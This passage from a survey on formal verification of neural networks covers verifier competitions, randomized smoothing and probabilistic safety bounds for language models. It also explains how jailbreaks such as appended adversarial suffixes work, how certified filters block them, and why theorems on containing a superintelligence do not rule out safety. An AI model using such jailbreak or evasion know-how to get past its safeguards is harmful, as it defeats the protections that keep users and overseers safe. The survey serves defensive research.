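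Suppose there are three tokens, each score lies between 0 and 1, and the coefficients are 0, 1 and 2. Each weight is at least $1/(1+2e) \approx 0.155$, so bounding the weights separately gives a lower bound of $3 \times 0.155 \approx 0.47$ for the sum. The true minimum is 0.64, reached when the first score is 1 and the other two are 0.

On a small attention model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the new method raised the share of correctly classified images with a certificate from 20.3% to 77.8%, for changes of up to 0.03 in each pixel. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

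### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools took part in the July 2026 competition. Its main track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. The table gives the results that Ladner and colleagues report for the top four tools and for SuperSimple, which is deliberately basic.

| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Problems settled | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% | 1 |
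| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% | 14 |

α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It had also won the year before, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools. Vibecheck is new. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8, and it was one of only five tools without a penalty.

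SuperSimple searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds once, without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, which suggests that the more elaborate methods matter mainly for proofs.

The winner's 93.8% is not an estimate of how many practical questions a verifier can settle. Nearly a third of the problems came from one benchmark of very small sentence classifiers, with about 4,000 parameters each, and the top two tools settled all of them. In some other benchmarks, the designers had removed problems that were too easy. The results vary a lot with the type of network:

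| Benchmark | Network | Condition | Result of α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 ReLUs | Ten rules about collision advice | 139 proved and 47 refuted, out of 186 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million parameters | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 proved, out of 18 |
| Vision transformers | Two or three layers | Same label after changes of up to 1/255 | 123 proved, out of 200 |
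| Traffic signs | About 1–2 million parameters, most limited to +1 or −1 | Same label after changes of five different sizes | 0 proved and 36 refuted, out of 45 |

The original ACAS Xu checks by Katz and colleagues took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In a 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The network broke the rule in 47 of them. At most 15 of those 47 involved a rule applied to a network on which Katz and colleagues had not tested it.

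Size alone does not make a network hard to verify. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the 18 properties of VGGNet16, a large image classifier, in less than half a minute each and the other three in about 18 minutes each. When only one pixel can change, most ReLUs stay in the same state, so few need to be split. Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. The program Relusplitter rewrites a network into an equivalent one whose ReLUs switch state more often, which makes the same property harder to prove.

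The transformer benchmark uses models cut down to two or three layers with three attention heads each, because full-sized ones would have been too hard to verify. These models classify only about 60% of unmodified images correctly. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems at about one second each, including many that no other tool settled. The benchmark's designers had removed most problems with counterexamples beforehand, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. A program that always answered "proved" could have earned the same score. ACT's answers may all be correct, but the competition provides little evidence either way.

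### Certified accuracy

Standard accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no change of size $\varepsilon$ or less alters the answer. Ladner and colleagues give both figures for six networks, each tested on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows four of these networks. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small photographs in 10 and 200 categories, respectively.

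| Images and $\varepsilon$ | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |

An $\varepsilon$ of 8/255 lets each colour value move by up to 8 levels out of 256, a change people can barely see. For the CNN-7 network at this size, the two accuracies differ by 21.7 percentage points, and timeouts can account for at most 1.3 of them. So for about 20% of the test images, the network gives the right answer but some tiny change makes it wrong, and a better verifier could not prove it robust on those images. For the wide network at 2/255, timeouts could account for more than half of the gap, so it may be more robust than anyone has been able to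 prove.

These networks are also less accurate than ordinary ones, which classify over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their developers used certified training, which computes interval bounds and penalises the network when the bounds allow a wrong answer. This makes the network easier to verify but rules out many weights that would have made it more accurate. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, mentions this loss of accuracy as one reason certified training has found little practical use.

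Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out after 1,000 seconds, using about 35 days of computing time in total.

### Randomized smoothing

The methods so far have to follow the calculation through every layer. Randomized smoothing only needs to run the network, so it works for networks of any size and design. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved how large a change it can certify. The method replaces the original classifier $f$ with a smoothed classifier $g$. To classify an image $x$, $g$ adds random noise to many copies of $x$, has $f$ classify each copy, and returns the most common label:

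$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I) .$$

Suppose $f$ assigns the label $c$ to a noisy copy with probability $p > \tfrac12$. If an attacker moves $x$ by a distance $d$, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and $p$ may fall. Write $\Phi(t)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. The worst case is a classifier whose region for $c$ ends at a flat boundary at right angles to the move. The new probability is then

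$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma\big) ,$$

which stays above one half as long as

$$d < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p) .$$

No change shorter than $R$ can therefore alter the answer of $g$.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so the certifier estimates it from a sample. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.25, and $f$ gives the same label to all 100,000 noisy copies in the sample. Then $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993$ with 99.9% confidence, and $R$ is about 0.95. This is the largest radius that a sample of this size can give at the same $\sigma$ and confidence.

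$R$ is a straight-line distance over all of an image's colour values together. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values, and changing each by 8/255 moves the image by $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$, well beyond the certified 0.95. The certificate covers changes of about 4/255 to every value, or larger changes to fewer values.

The 99.9% refers only to the sampling. For any one image, the chance that an unlucky sample produces a false certificate is at most 1 in 1,000. If the certificate is correct, it covers every change within the radius, including the worst one an attacker could find. But an attacker who can resubmit the same image gets a new sample each time, and after 1,000 attempts the chance of at least one false certificate could be as high as 63%. Lowering the allowed error to one in a million reduces this risk and shrinks the radius in the example only slightly, from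 0.95 to 0.91.

The certificate also applies only to $g$, so the deployed system has to use $g$ and run the network many times for each answer.

Two tools in the competition, NNV and n2v, offer a different probabilistic guarantee based on conformal prediction. This method uses the network's outputs on randomly drawn inputs to predict its behavior on further random draws. It scales better to large networks but gives little protection against attackers, because they don't choose inputs at random.

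### Wrong verdicts and rounding errors

The 13 tools in the 2026 competition received 1,135 penalties in total, most of them not for dangerous errors. One tool, Agate, received 955, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug that garbled its counterexamples. A bad counterexample is a false alarm, whereas a false proof can let an unsafe network into use. The published totals do not separate the two kinds of error.

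The tool SobolBox is unsound by design. It samples inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports a property as proved if none of the outputs it finds violates it. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox received two penalties for such results on a benchmark of image generators.

To catch unsound tools, the organisers need problems with known answers. One benchmark turns 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, into networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does. Four tools settled all 100 correctly, while SuperSimple received its 14 penalties on this benchmark. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches rarely find. The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench, and their own tool received its only penalty on it.

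Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A verdict of "proved" is harder to check, because the tools do not have to supply evidence. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require proofs that a separate program can check. For branch and bound, such a proof could list the parts the verifier split the problem into, with a bound for each. A small checker would then confirm the bounds and check that the parts cover all of $X$.

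Even a verifier without bugs can be wrong about a deployed network if it treats floating-point numbers as exact, as Szász and colleagues showed with specially built networks. The verifier's own calculations also round, so a computed bound may be slightly too tight. Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up fixes this, but makes the verifier somewhat slower and less precise. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. Rezazadeh and Davoodi acknowledge that their theorems concern real numbers, while most of their experiments used ordinary floating-point software.

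The deployed network also rounds its calculations, so its results depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. A proof has to allow for every order that might occur, unless the operator fixes the order. Requiring the winning score to lead by a small margin helps with ordinary networks, but not with networks built to amplify a tiny rounding difference.

The competition had to change its rules because of such cases. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that narrowly missed the stated conditions, within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input of a counterexample has to meet the conditions exactly. If the output misses them by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise a tool that reported a proof. They run every counterexample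 in one fixed software environment, which makes the scoring reproducible, but a borderline counterexample might still fail in another.

### What a certificate covers in use

Before deployment, developers certify a classifier's answers on test images that the deployed classifier will almost never see again. A certified accuracy of 35.49% is therefore a statistical estimate of how the network will do on similar new images. To get a guarantee about a new image, the system has to run the certifier on that image. Tobler and colleagues designed their certifier for this, with the slow part done in advance. Branch and bound is usually too slow because it can run for 1,000 seconds without finding an answer.

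A certificate computed while a system is in use guarantees that small changes to the image would not alter the label, but the label may still be wrong. A classifier that labels every image a cat is perfectly robust, yet it is right on only 10% of CIFAR-10 images. A system that acts only on certified answers is therefore protected against small manipulations of its input but can still make ordinary mistakes.

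The changes that a certificate covers can be much smaller than those a deployed system meets. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark tests whether an indoor robot still recognises an object after its camera moves slightly. The leading tools proved this for 93 of 100 problems, but the movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre, or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Another benchmark covers a more realistic change, the slanting of handwritten digits. A second network generates the slanted images, so the proof applies to real handwriting only to the extent that the generated images resemble it.

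Proofs are more useful when a few numbers describe every situation the network can face. The ACAS Xu rules cover whole regions of such numbers, so they apply to situations that no one has tested. A benchmark called cersyve combines a controller with a model of the machine it controls. The verifier must prove that a set of states contains no unsafe ones and that the controller keeps the machine within that set once it is there. This is an invariant, like the one for Lamport's buffer, so it covers runs of any length. The best tools proved this for six of the 12 networks and refuted it for the other six. These networks have at most about 4,000 parameters and six inputs. The guarantee also depends on how accurately the model describes the machine.

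Dolcetti and colleagues object that researchers mostly verify models that nobody deploys, and verify models instead of whole systems. Most networks in the competition have at most a few million parameters, while large language models can have hundreds of billions, and a text generator has no single label that a certificate could guarantee will stay the same. A deployed classifier also depends on a camera, on code that crops and rescales the picture, and on software that acts on the label. A certificate for changes of 8/255 covers only the pixel values that reach the network, so if the cropping code cuts out a pedestrian, the network can classify the road as empty and that answer can still be certified.

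## Guarantees about language models

Unlike an image classifier, which always gives the same picture the same label, a language model can refuse a prompt in one run and give a harmful answer to it in the next. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, software uses those probabilities to draw the next token at random, and the process repeats until the response ends. A proof therefore usually has to bound the probability of a harmful response.

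Prompts also lack a property that robustness certificates rely on, which is that small changes to an input barely change its meaning. Shifting every pixel slightly leaves a picture almost unchanged, but replacing one word can turn a question about preventing a crime into one about committing it. A verifier cannot try every prompt either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ prompts of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model may have to check every prompt before it can prove a claim about all of them.

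No formula fully defines harm either, so researchers use an automated judge, a program that accepts or rejects each response. The judge can be a list of forbidden words, a code scanner or a trained classifier, and every guarantee is about which responses it accepts or rejects.

Analysing the weights directly, for example with bound propagation, doesn't scale to large language models and gives bounds that are too loose to be useful. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) adds that companies keep the weights of their most advanced models secret. Most methods for language models therefore run the model and analyse its outputs.

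### BEAVER: bounds for one prompt

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, a paper first posted in December 2025 and since revised, compute bounds that are certain to contain the probability of an acceptable response to a given prompt. If a response $s$ consists of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the model produces it with probability

$$\mu(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}) .$$

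The quantity to bound, $P$, is the sum of $\mu(s)$ over all acceptable responses. There are far too many responses to add up, so BEAVER adds up the most probable ones and keeps track of how much probability is left. At any moment the accepted responses hold some probability $S$, the rejected ones hold $V$, and the responses it has not yet finished or judged hold $U$. These three add up to 1, so

$$S \;\le\; P \;\le\; S + U = 1 - V .$$

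Suppose someone asks a model for a stranger's email address, and the judge rejects any response that contains the address. To keep the example short, we treat the address as a single token.

| Step | Satisfying | Violating | Unresolved | Bounds on $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on the prompt. The response starts with "Sorry" (0.70), the address (0.25) or something else (0.05). | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
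| Run it on "Sorry". The response ends there (0.63) or continues (0.07). The judge accepts the finished one. | 0.63 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.63 to 1 |
| Run it on the address. The response ends there (0.20) or continues (0.05). The judge rejects the finished one. | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.63 to 0.80 |

Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if $P$ is at least 0.9 and risky if it is lower. Here $P$ can't exceed 0.80 even if every unresolved response is acceptable, so BEAVER certifies the prompt as risky. To certify a prompt as safe, BEAVER would need a lower bound of at least 0.9. If the bounds lie on both sides of 0.9, the prompt remains unclassified.

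The verifier can take a shortcut with some judges. Once a response contains the address, nothing the model adds can remove it, so the verifier can reject all 0.25 at once. That lowers the upper bound to 0.75 and makes the third run unnecessary.

BEAVER always works on the most probable unresolved response, and stops when none has a probability above a chosen tolerance. A response is never more probable than its beginning, so any verifier of this kind must run the model on every unfinished response above the tolerance. BEAVER runs it on no others, so no such verifier can reach the tolerance with fewer runs. In the example, three runs are enough for a tolerance of 0.1. Stopping the search early still gives valid bounds.

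### Results for five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They see open-weight models as its main application, because users can remove any filter around them. BEAVER needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on a model they reach only through an API.

Each of the three tasks had 300 prompts, which combined a request with adversarial instructions to comply. In the privacy task, the judge rejected responses containing any of 3,294 email addresses from a public archive of Enron emails. In the coding task, a scanner looked for insecure patterns in C and C++. In the toxicity task, the Detoxify classifier scored the text. Responses could be at most 16 tokens long in the privacy task and 32 in the other two. The table gives the number of prompts that BEAVER certified as risky, certified as safe and left undecided.

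| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Across all 4,500 checks, BEAVER certified 2,329 prompts as risky and 1,073 as safe. Most of the safe results came from the privacy task, where responses are short and predictable. Safety is harder to certify when a model can phrase an acceptable answer in many ways, because each phrasing's probability may fall below the tolerance. For Qwen3-4B on code, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the number of safe prompts from 24 to 93, but took 28 times as many model runs.

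Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a verifier that samples whole responses at random and counts only the probability of the distinct responses drawn. On toxicity, BEAVER certified that 7.6 times as many prompts were risky, using less than a quarter as many model runs. On code, it certified 1.2 times as many. On privacy, the two certified about the same number, though the sampling verifier needed 13 times as many runs.

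Despite the factor of 7.6, ordinary sampling could also detect these risks. On Gemma-3-12B, the average probability of a toxic response was at least 68%. If seven out of ten sampled responses are toxic, the true probability is at least 35% with 95% confidence, far above the 10% threshold for a risky prompt. BEAVER adds a bound with no sampling error. Even so, two runs with the same settings classified three to six of the 300 prompts differently, because the software serving the model returned slightly different probabilities each time.

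"Safe" is also a weak label here, since up to one in ten responses to a safe prompt can violate the rule, for example by being toxic. A much stricter threshold would need different settings, because BEAVER saves memory by dropping improbable tokens and counting their probability as unresolved. On code, the dropped probability averaged 2.4%, which is too much to verify an average prompt at a threshold of 0.99.

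### One prompt, one judge, one setting

Each bound applies only to the exact wording of one prompt. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) found that replacing a word with a synonym could change a model's behaviour significantly. Their tool, LLMChecker, follows only the most likely tokens at each step and computes exact probabilities for the sequences it keeps. If the tokens kept at each step hold 90% of the probability, the sequences kept after ten steps hold only about 35%. LLMChecker can therefore report zero bias while leaving about 65% of the probability unexamined. BEAVER's upper bound accounts for the unexamined probability.

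Each bound also depends on one judge. If Detoxify fails to flag an insult, BEAVER counts the response as acceptable, and the bound is still correct, but only about what Detoxify flags.

The results also depend on the sampling settings. The main experiments used the model's unmodified probabilities, but operators often raise the probability of the likelier tokens. When Qwen3-4B always chose the most probable token, the number of prompts certified as risky for toxicity fell from 52 to 31, and no prompts were left undecided. An operator therefore has to verify the model under the settings it will use. BEAVER takes about two minutes per prompt for code and toxicity, so it is better suited to checks before release than to checks on each user's message.

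Length is a harder limit, because the number of probable beginnings grows with the length of the response. Thirty-two tokens make a sentence or two, but a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten prompts and bounded only the answer that followed each chain. In the coding task, among chains whose draft code had passed the scanner, 22% for one model and 49% for another still led to an answer that BEAVER certified as risky. In the cases they inspected, the draft had passed only because it stopped before the insecure line.

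In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for harmful responses that are too rare to turn up in a sample. They compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless responses to find a direction associated with harm, then explore the partial responses whose activations point that way. The direction only guides the search, so an error in it doesn't invalidate the resulting lower bound on the probability of a harmful response. The bound is sound because it is the sum of the exact probabilities of the harmful responses found, and the true total can't be smaller.

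The tests covered Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Microsoft's Phi-4, with responses of up to 128 tokens. For one prompt to Phi-4, the method proved that the probability of harm was at least $3 \times 10^{-14}$, while sampling with a similar budget only placed it between 0 and 0.28. Nobody would encounter a response that rare by chance, but for a prompt to the smaller Llama model, the lower bound reached about six in ten million, which could matter for a very popular service.

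This method can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe, since the true probability may be far above the lower bound. The judge was also crude. In one test, it rejected any response that named one of three software tools, including one that warned the user that hacking is illegal and then listed a common networking package.

### Certificates for a distribution of prompts

A developer who can't verify every prompt can draw prompts at random from a stated distribution and count the failures. If $n$ independent prompts produce no failure, then with confidence $1-\alpha$ the failure rate is at most

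$$1 - (\alpha/2)^{1/n} .$$

If a model is tested on 300 randomly sampled prompts and never fails, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate has an upper limit of 1.2%. To show at the same confidence level that failures are rarer than one in a million, a developer would need about 3.7 million prompts without a failure. The method works for models of any size, including those behind an API, because it uses only their responses.

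Defining a useful distribution is the difficult part. Chaudhary and colleagues developed Lumos, a programming language for this purpose, in which a graph describes the possible situations. For conversations, each node can be a harmful question, with links between questions of similar meaning. A random path through the graph is then a conversation that returns to the same subject from different angles. The certificate bounds the share of such conversations in which the model gives a harmful answer.

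Researchers certified with high confidence that Qwen-VL, a model that takes images and text, gave incorrect or unsafe responses at least 90% of the time in driving scenes with a right turn in the rain. Some of them had already used similar certificates for fairness, reading comprehension and agents' choice of tools.

Wadhwa and colleagues combined this approach with BEAVER. They found with 95% confidence that, for each of their five models, at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy distribution were risky. In the toxicity distribution, the minimum ranged from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B. These figures count open prompts as not risky, so they give a lower bound on the share of risky prompts but no upper bound.

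A low failure rate is useful evidence about ordinary users if the sampled prompts resemble what they write, but it is much weaker evidence about attackers. If one prompt in a million defeats a model's safeguards, a sample of 300 will almost certainly miss it, while an attacker needs to find it only once and can then share it. Chaudhary and colleagues regard some such failures as inevitable and consider statistical certification the strongest guarantee available for deployed systems.

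### Filters for altered prompts

Some defences do cover every prompt an attacker could choose from a set. They mostly target jailbreaks, which are prompts altered to get past a model's safeguards. One common attack adds apparently meaningless text to the end of a harmful request. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) describes a defence called erase-and-check. It removes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit $d$, and runs a safety filter on every version. If the filter flags any of them, the system treats the prompt as harmful.

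The proof is that if an attacker adds at most $d$ tokens to the end of a request, one of the shortened versions the system checks is the original request. So if the filter flags the original, the system also catches it with any such ending, including those nobody has invented yet. The certified accuracy is therefore the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests, which was 92% for one filter and 99% for another.

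The guarantee does not cover an attacker who rephrases the request, because erasing tokens never recovers the original. Erasing tokens also makes false alarms more likely. For example, without its last word, "How do I build a bomb shelter" becomes a request that any filter should flag. If the added tokens can be anywhere, the number of versions the system has to check also rises quickly, reaching 166,751 for up to three added tokens in a prompt of 100.

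Other defences adapt randomized smoothing to text. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. Its original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once at least $k$ characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because the attack success rate declines gradually as more characters change. The paper therefore assumes only that an attack with at least $k$ changed characters succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

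The result depends heavily on $\varepsilon$, the probability that the attack still works on a copy with enough changes. With ten such copies, the attack works on a majority 0.6% of the time if $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, and 97% of the time if it is 0.8. Researchers estimate $\varepsilon$ from known attacks, so a new attack that survives spelling changes better may break the assumption.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, delete random tokens instead, which allows a guarantee without assumptions about how attacks behave. Suppose a prompt has 50 tokens, the system keeps 5 at random, and an attacker has changed 3. The chance that none of the changed tokens survives is

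$$\binom{47}{5} \Big/ \binom{50}{5} \approx 0.72 .$$

The attacker can therefore affect at most 28% of the votes, so if the model refuses 80% of the shortened versions of the original prompt, it will still refuse a majority after the attacker changes any three tokens. A model can hardly understand a prompt with nine-tenths of its tokens missing, so Cheng and colleagues trained theirs to handle such prompts. On Llama-3, the defence reduced the success rate of one family of attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% while keeping 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless prompts. These figures are test results, whereas the certificate covers any attack that changes few enough tokens.

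*CluCERT* (2025) certifies answers against synonym substitutions, using 1,000 altered versions of each input. It was tested on film reviews, news topics and school mathematics, where the answer is a label or a number. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) alters a prompt and then repairs it to preserve more of its meaning, and also works with closed models. All these defences can screen incoming prompts, but their certificates don't cover a harmful request written in the attacker's own words.

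### Proofs from a transformer's weights

Proofs based on a model's weights can cover a continuous range of inputs without sampling, but so far only for very small transformers. In synthetic tests of attention, the exact softmax bound of Rezazadeh and Davoodi certified 18% of cases with 4 tokens, 5.3% with 8, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32. Prompts to language models often have thousands of tokens. When Rezazadeh and Davoodi added the layers that normally follow attention, certified accuracy on small pictures of clothing was 14.0%, compared with 5.6% for an earlier method.

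Agarwal and colleagues try to replace the transformer with something easier to verify. They first rewrite the attention of a one-layer transformer as a recurrent network, which reads tokens one by one and keeps running totals. They then approximate this network with a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a number on each transition. Efficient algorithms already exist for weighted automata.

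Building the automaton requires a table of the transformer's outputs for every combination of a beginning and an ending up to some length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the table has about $10^{10}$ entries if each part has at most one token, and $10^{20}$ if each has at most two. A proof about the automaton applies to the transformer only as far as the automaton approximates it accurately.

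### Compact proofs from interpretability

Verification might work better if it drew on an understanding of how the network works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the method a network has learned from its weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such explanations to shorten proofs. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, which is few enough to check them all. This brute-force proof gives each model's exact accuracy, which averages 99.92%.

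The researchers studied the weights and found that the models give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the one just below it, then copy what they attend to. They also proved that a model is right on a sequence if it is right on certain related sequences with at most three different numbers. A proof that checks only these simpler sequences takes about four million times fewer operations and still guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

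Shorter proofs rely more on the explanation. One such proof treats attention as depending almost entirely on the size of each number and assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. This cuts the number of operations by another factor of 16, but the proof guarantees only 70.2%. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, and more accurate explanations gave stronger ones.

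These bounds cover every possible input without sampling, but they concern average accuracy. A bound of 95.3% allows errors on up to 4.7% of inputs, and an attacker could look for those inputs. The task also has an exact specification, and no such specification exists for harm.

The main obstacle to proving guarantees about larger networks is that small errors add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, the resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, too large to prove anything useful. Depth makes this worse. If each layer can triple an error in the worst case, an error of 0.001 could grow to 59 after ten layers, even if the errors mostly cancel in practice.

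Later work has extended parts of the method. Gross and colleagues studied attention-only models, while *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) analyses the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the other main component of a transformer, in a model that does modular addition. The goal is to find proofs that require computation that grows with the number of weights, rather than the number of weights times the number of inputs. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how a proof could use a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into simpler features. Part of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron, and the paper proposes a way to measure that part.

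*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural-network verifiers to check explanations of how a network works. Its method searches for a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for some behaviour, and proves that the circuit agrees with the whole network over a continuous range of inputs. The experiments used image models.

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case proofs with estimates that assume unexplained errors behave typically. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, has pursued this idea. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for calculating a network's average output from its weights, without running it on samples. For wide networks, the method is substantially more efficient than sampling, and it may eventually help with events too rare to sample. The networks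 were random and untrained, and the true average can be higher or lower than the estimate.

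## What undecidability and incompleteness results rule out

Better methods may one day prove more about large networks, but some limits will remain however good the methods become. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can answer certain questions about every program. These theorems concern a single method that must work for every program, whereas a developer needs a proof only about the system it deploys. The theorems therefore don't establish the conclusion, drawn from them in a series of papers, that nobody can guarantee the safety of advanced AI.

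### Halting and Rice's theorem

A program either stops on a given input or runs forever. The halting problem is to find one method that determines which, for every program and every input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. Suppose a program called `halts` could do this. Someone could then write a program $G$ that reads a program's text and uses `halts` to predict whether that program stops when given its own text. $G$ then loops forever if the prediction is "stops", and stops if it is "runs forever". When $G$ is given its own text, the prediction is wrong either way.

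If a program stops, anyone can confirm this by running it and waiting. But a program that is still running after a million steps might stop at the next one, and no method can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it will never stop.

Rice's theorem (1953) extends this result to any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the example "This agent stays within its refund limit". Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem covers the function a program computes, while overspending or escaping from a sandbox happens during a run. Kang and Kim therefore prove directly from the halting problem that escape is undecidable.

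A gate like the payment agent's avoids the difficulty, because it can enforce a spending limit without predicting what a program will do.

### The containment result

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied the halting problem to AI. (A journal published the paper in 2021.) They consider a function $\text{Harm}(R, D)$ that determines whether a program $R$ with input $D$ will harm humans. To show that nobody can compute it for every program, they take an arbitrary machine $T$ with an input $I$ and build a program with two steps:

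1. Run $T$ on $I$.
2. Harm humans.

The first step runs entirely inside the computer and harms nobody. The program reaches the second step only if $T$ halts on $I$, so it is harmful exactly when $T$ halts on $I$. A method that computed $\text{Harm}$ for every program would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives a program of this kind. It checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The safe stays closed forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved it. Test runs of up to a million steps found nothing wrong.

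Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that containment is impossible, but their definition requires the controller to block every harmful run and allow every other run. A controller that blocks all harmful runs and a few harmless ones fails this definition, although it prevents all the harm. The theorem rules out perfectly separating harmful programs from harmless ones, which is more than safety requires.

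The proof also assumes that the program has an operation that harms humans. If the designer removes that operation or restricts access to it, the program can run $T$ indefinitely without hurting anyone. The proof itself relies on running $T$ being harmless. Whether engineers could isolate a superintelligence that well is a separate question about hardware and the people who read its output. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) describes powerful AI as uncontainable, but notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs".

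Alfonseca and colleagues argue that keeping to a restricted class of programs can't help designers with superintelligence, which would need a programming language that can express any computation and would take the state of the world as its input. But a system can run arbitrary computations and still have provable properties. The xv6 proof by Kaashoek and Zeldovich shows that no user program can corrupt the kernel's memory, even a program that simulates any machine $T$. The argument works better against a proof that a superintelligence will never do anything harmful in any sense, but such a proof would first need a formal definition of harm.

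### Why a failed search for exploits proves nothing

Kang and Kim start from the difference between showing that a program is dangerous and showing that it is safe. Let $\text{Viol}(P, x, s)$ mean that program $P$, run on input $x$ for $s$ steps, has broken its specification. Anyone can check this by running $P$ for $s$ steps. The two claims are then

$$\text{unsafe: } \exists x\, \exists s\; \text{Viol}(P,x,s), \qquad \text{safe: } \forall x\, \forall s\; \neg\text{Viol}(P,x,s) .$$

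Logicians call the first kind of statement $\Sigma_1$ and the second $\Pi_1$. The single $x$ and $s$ given by an exploit are enough to prove the program unsafe, but no single run can prove it safe, because safety is a claim about all runs.

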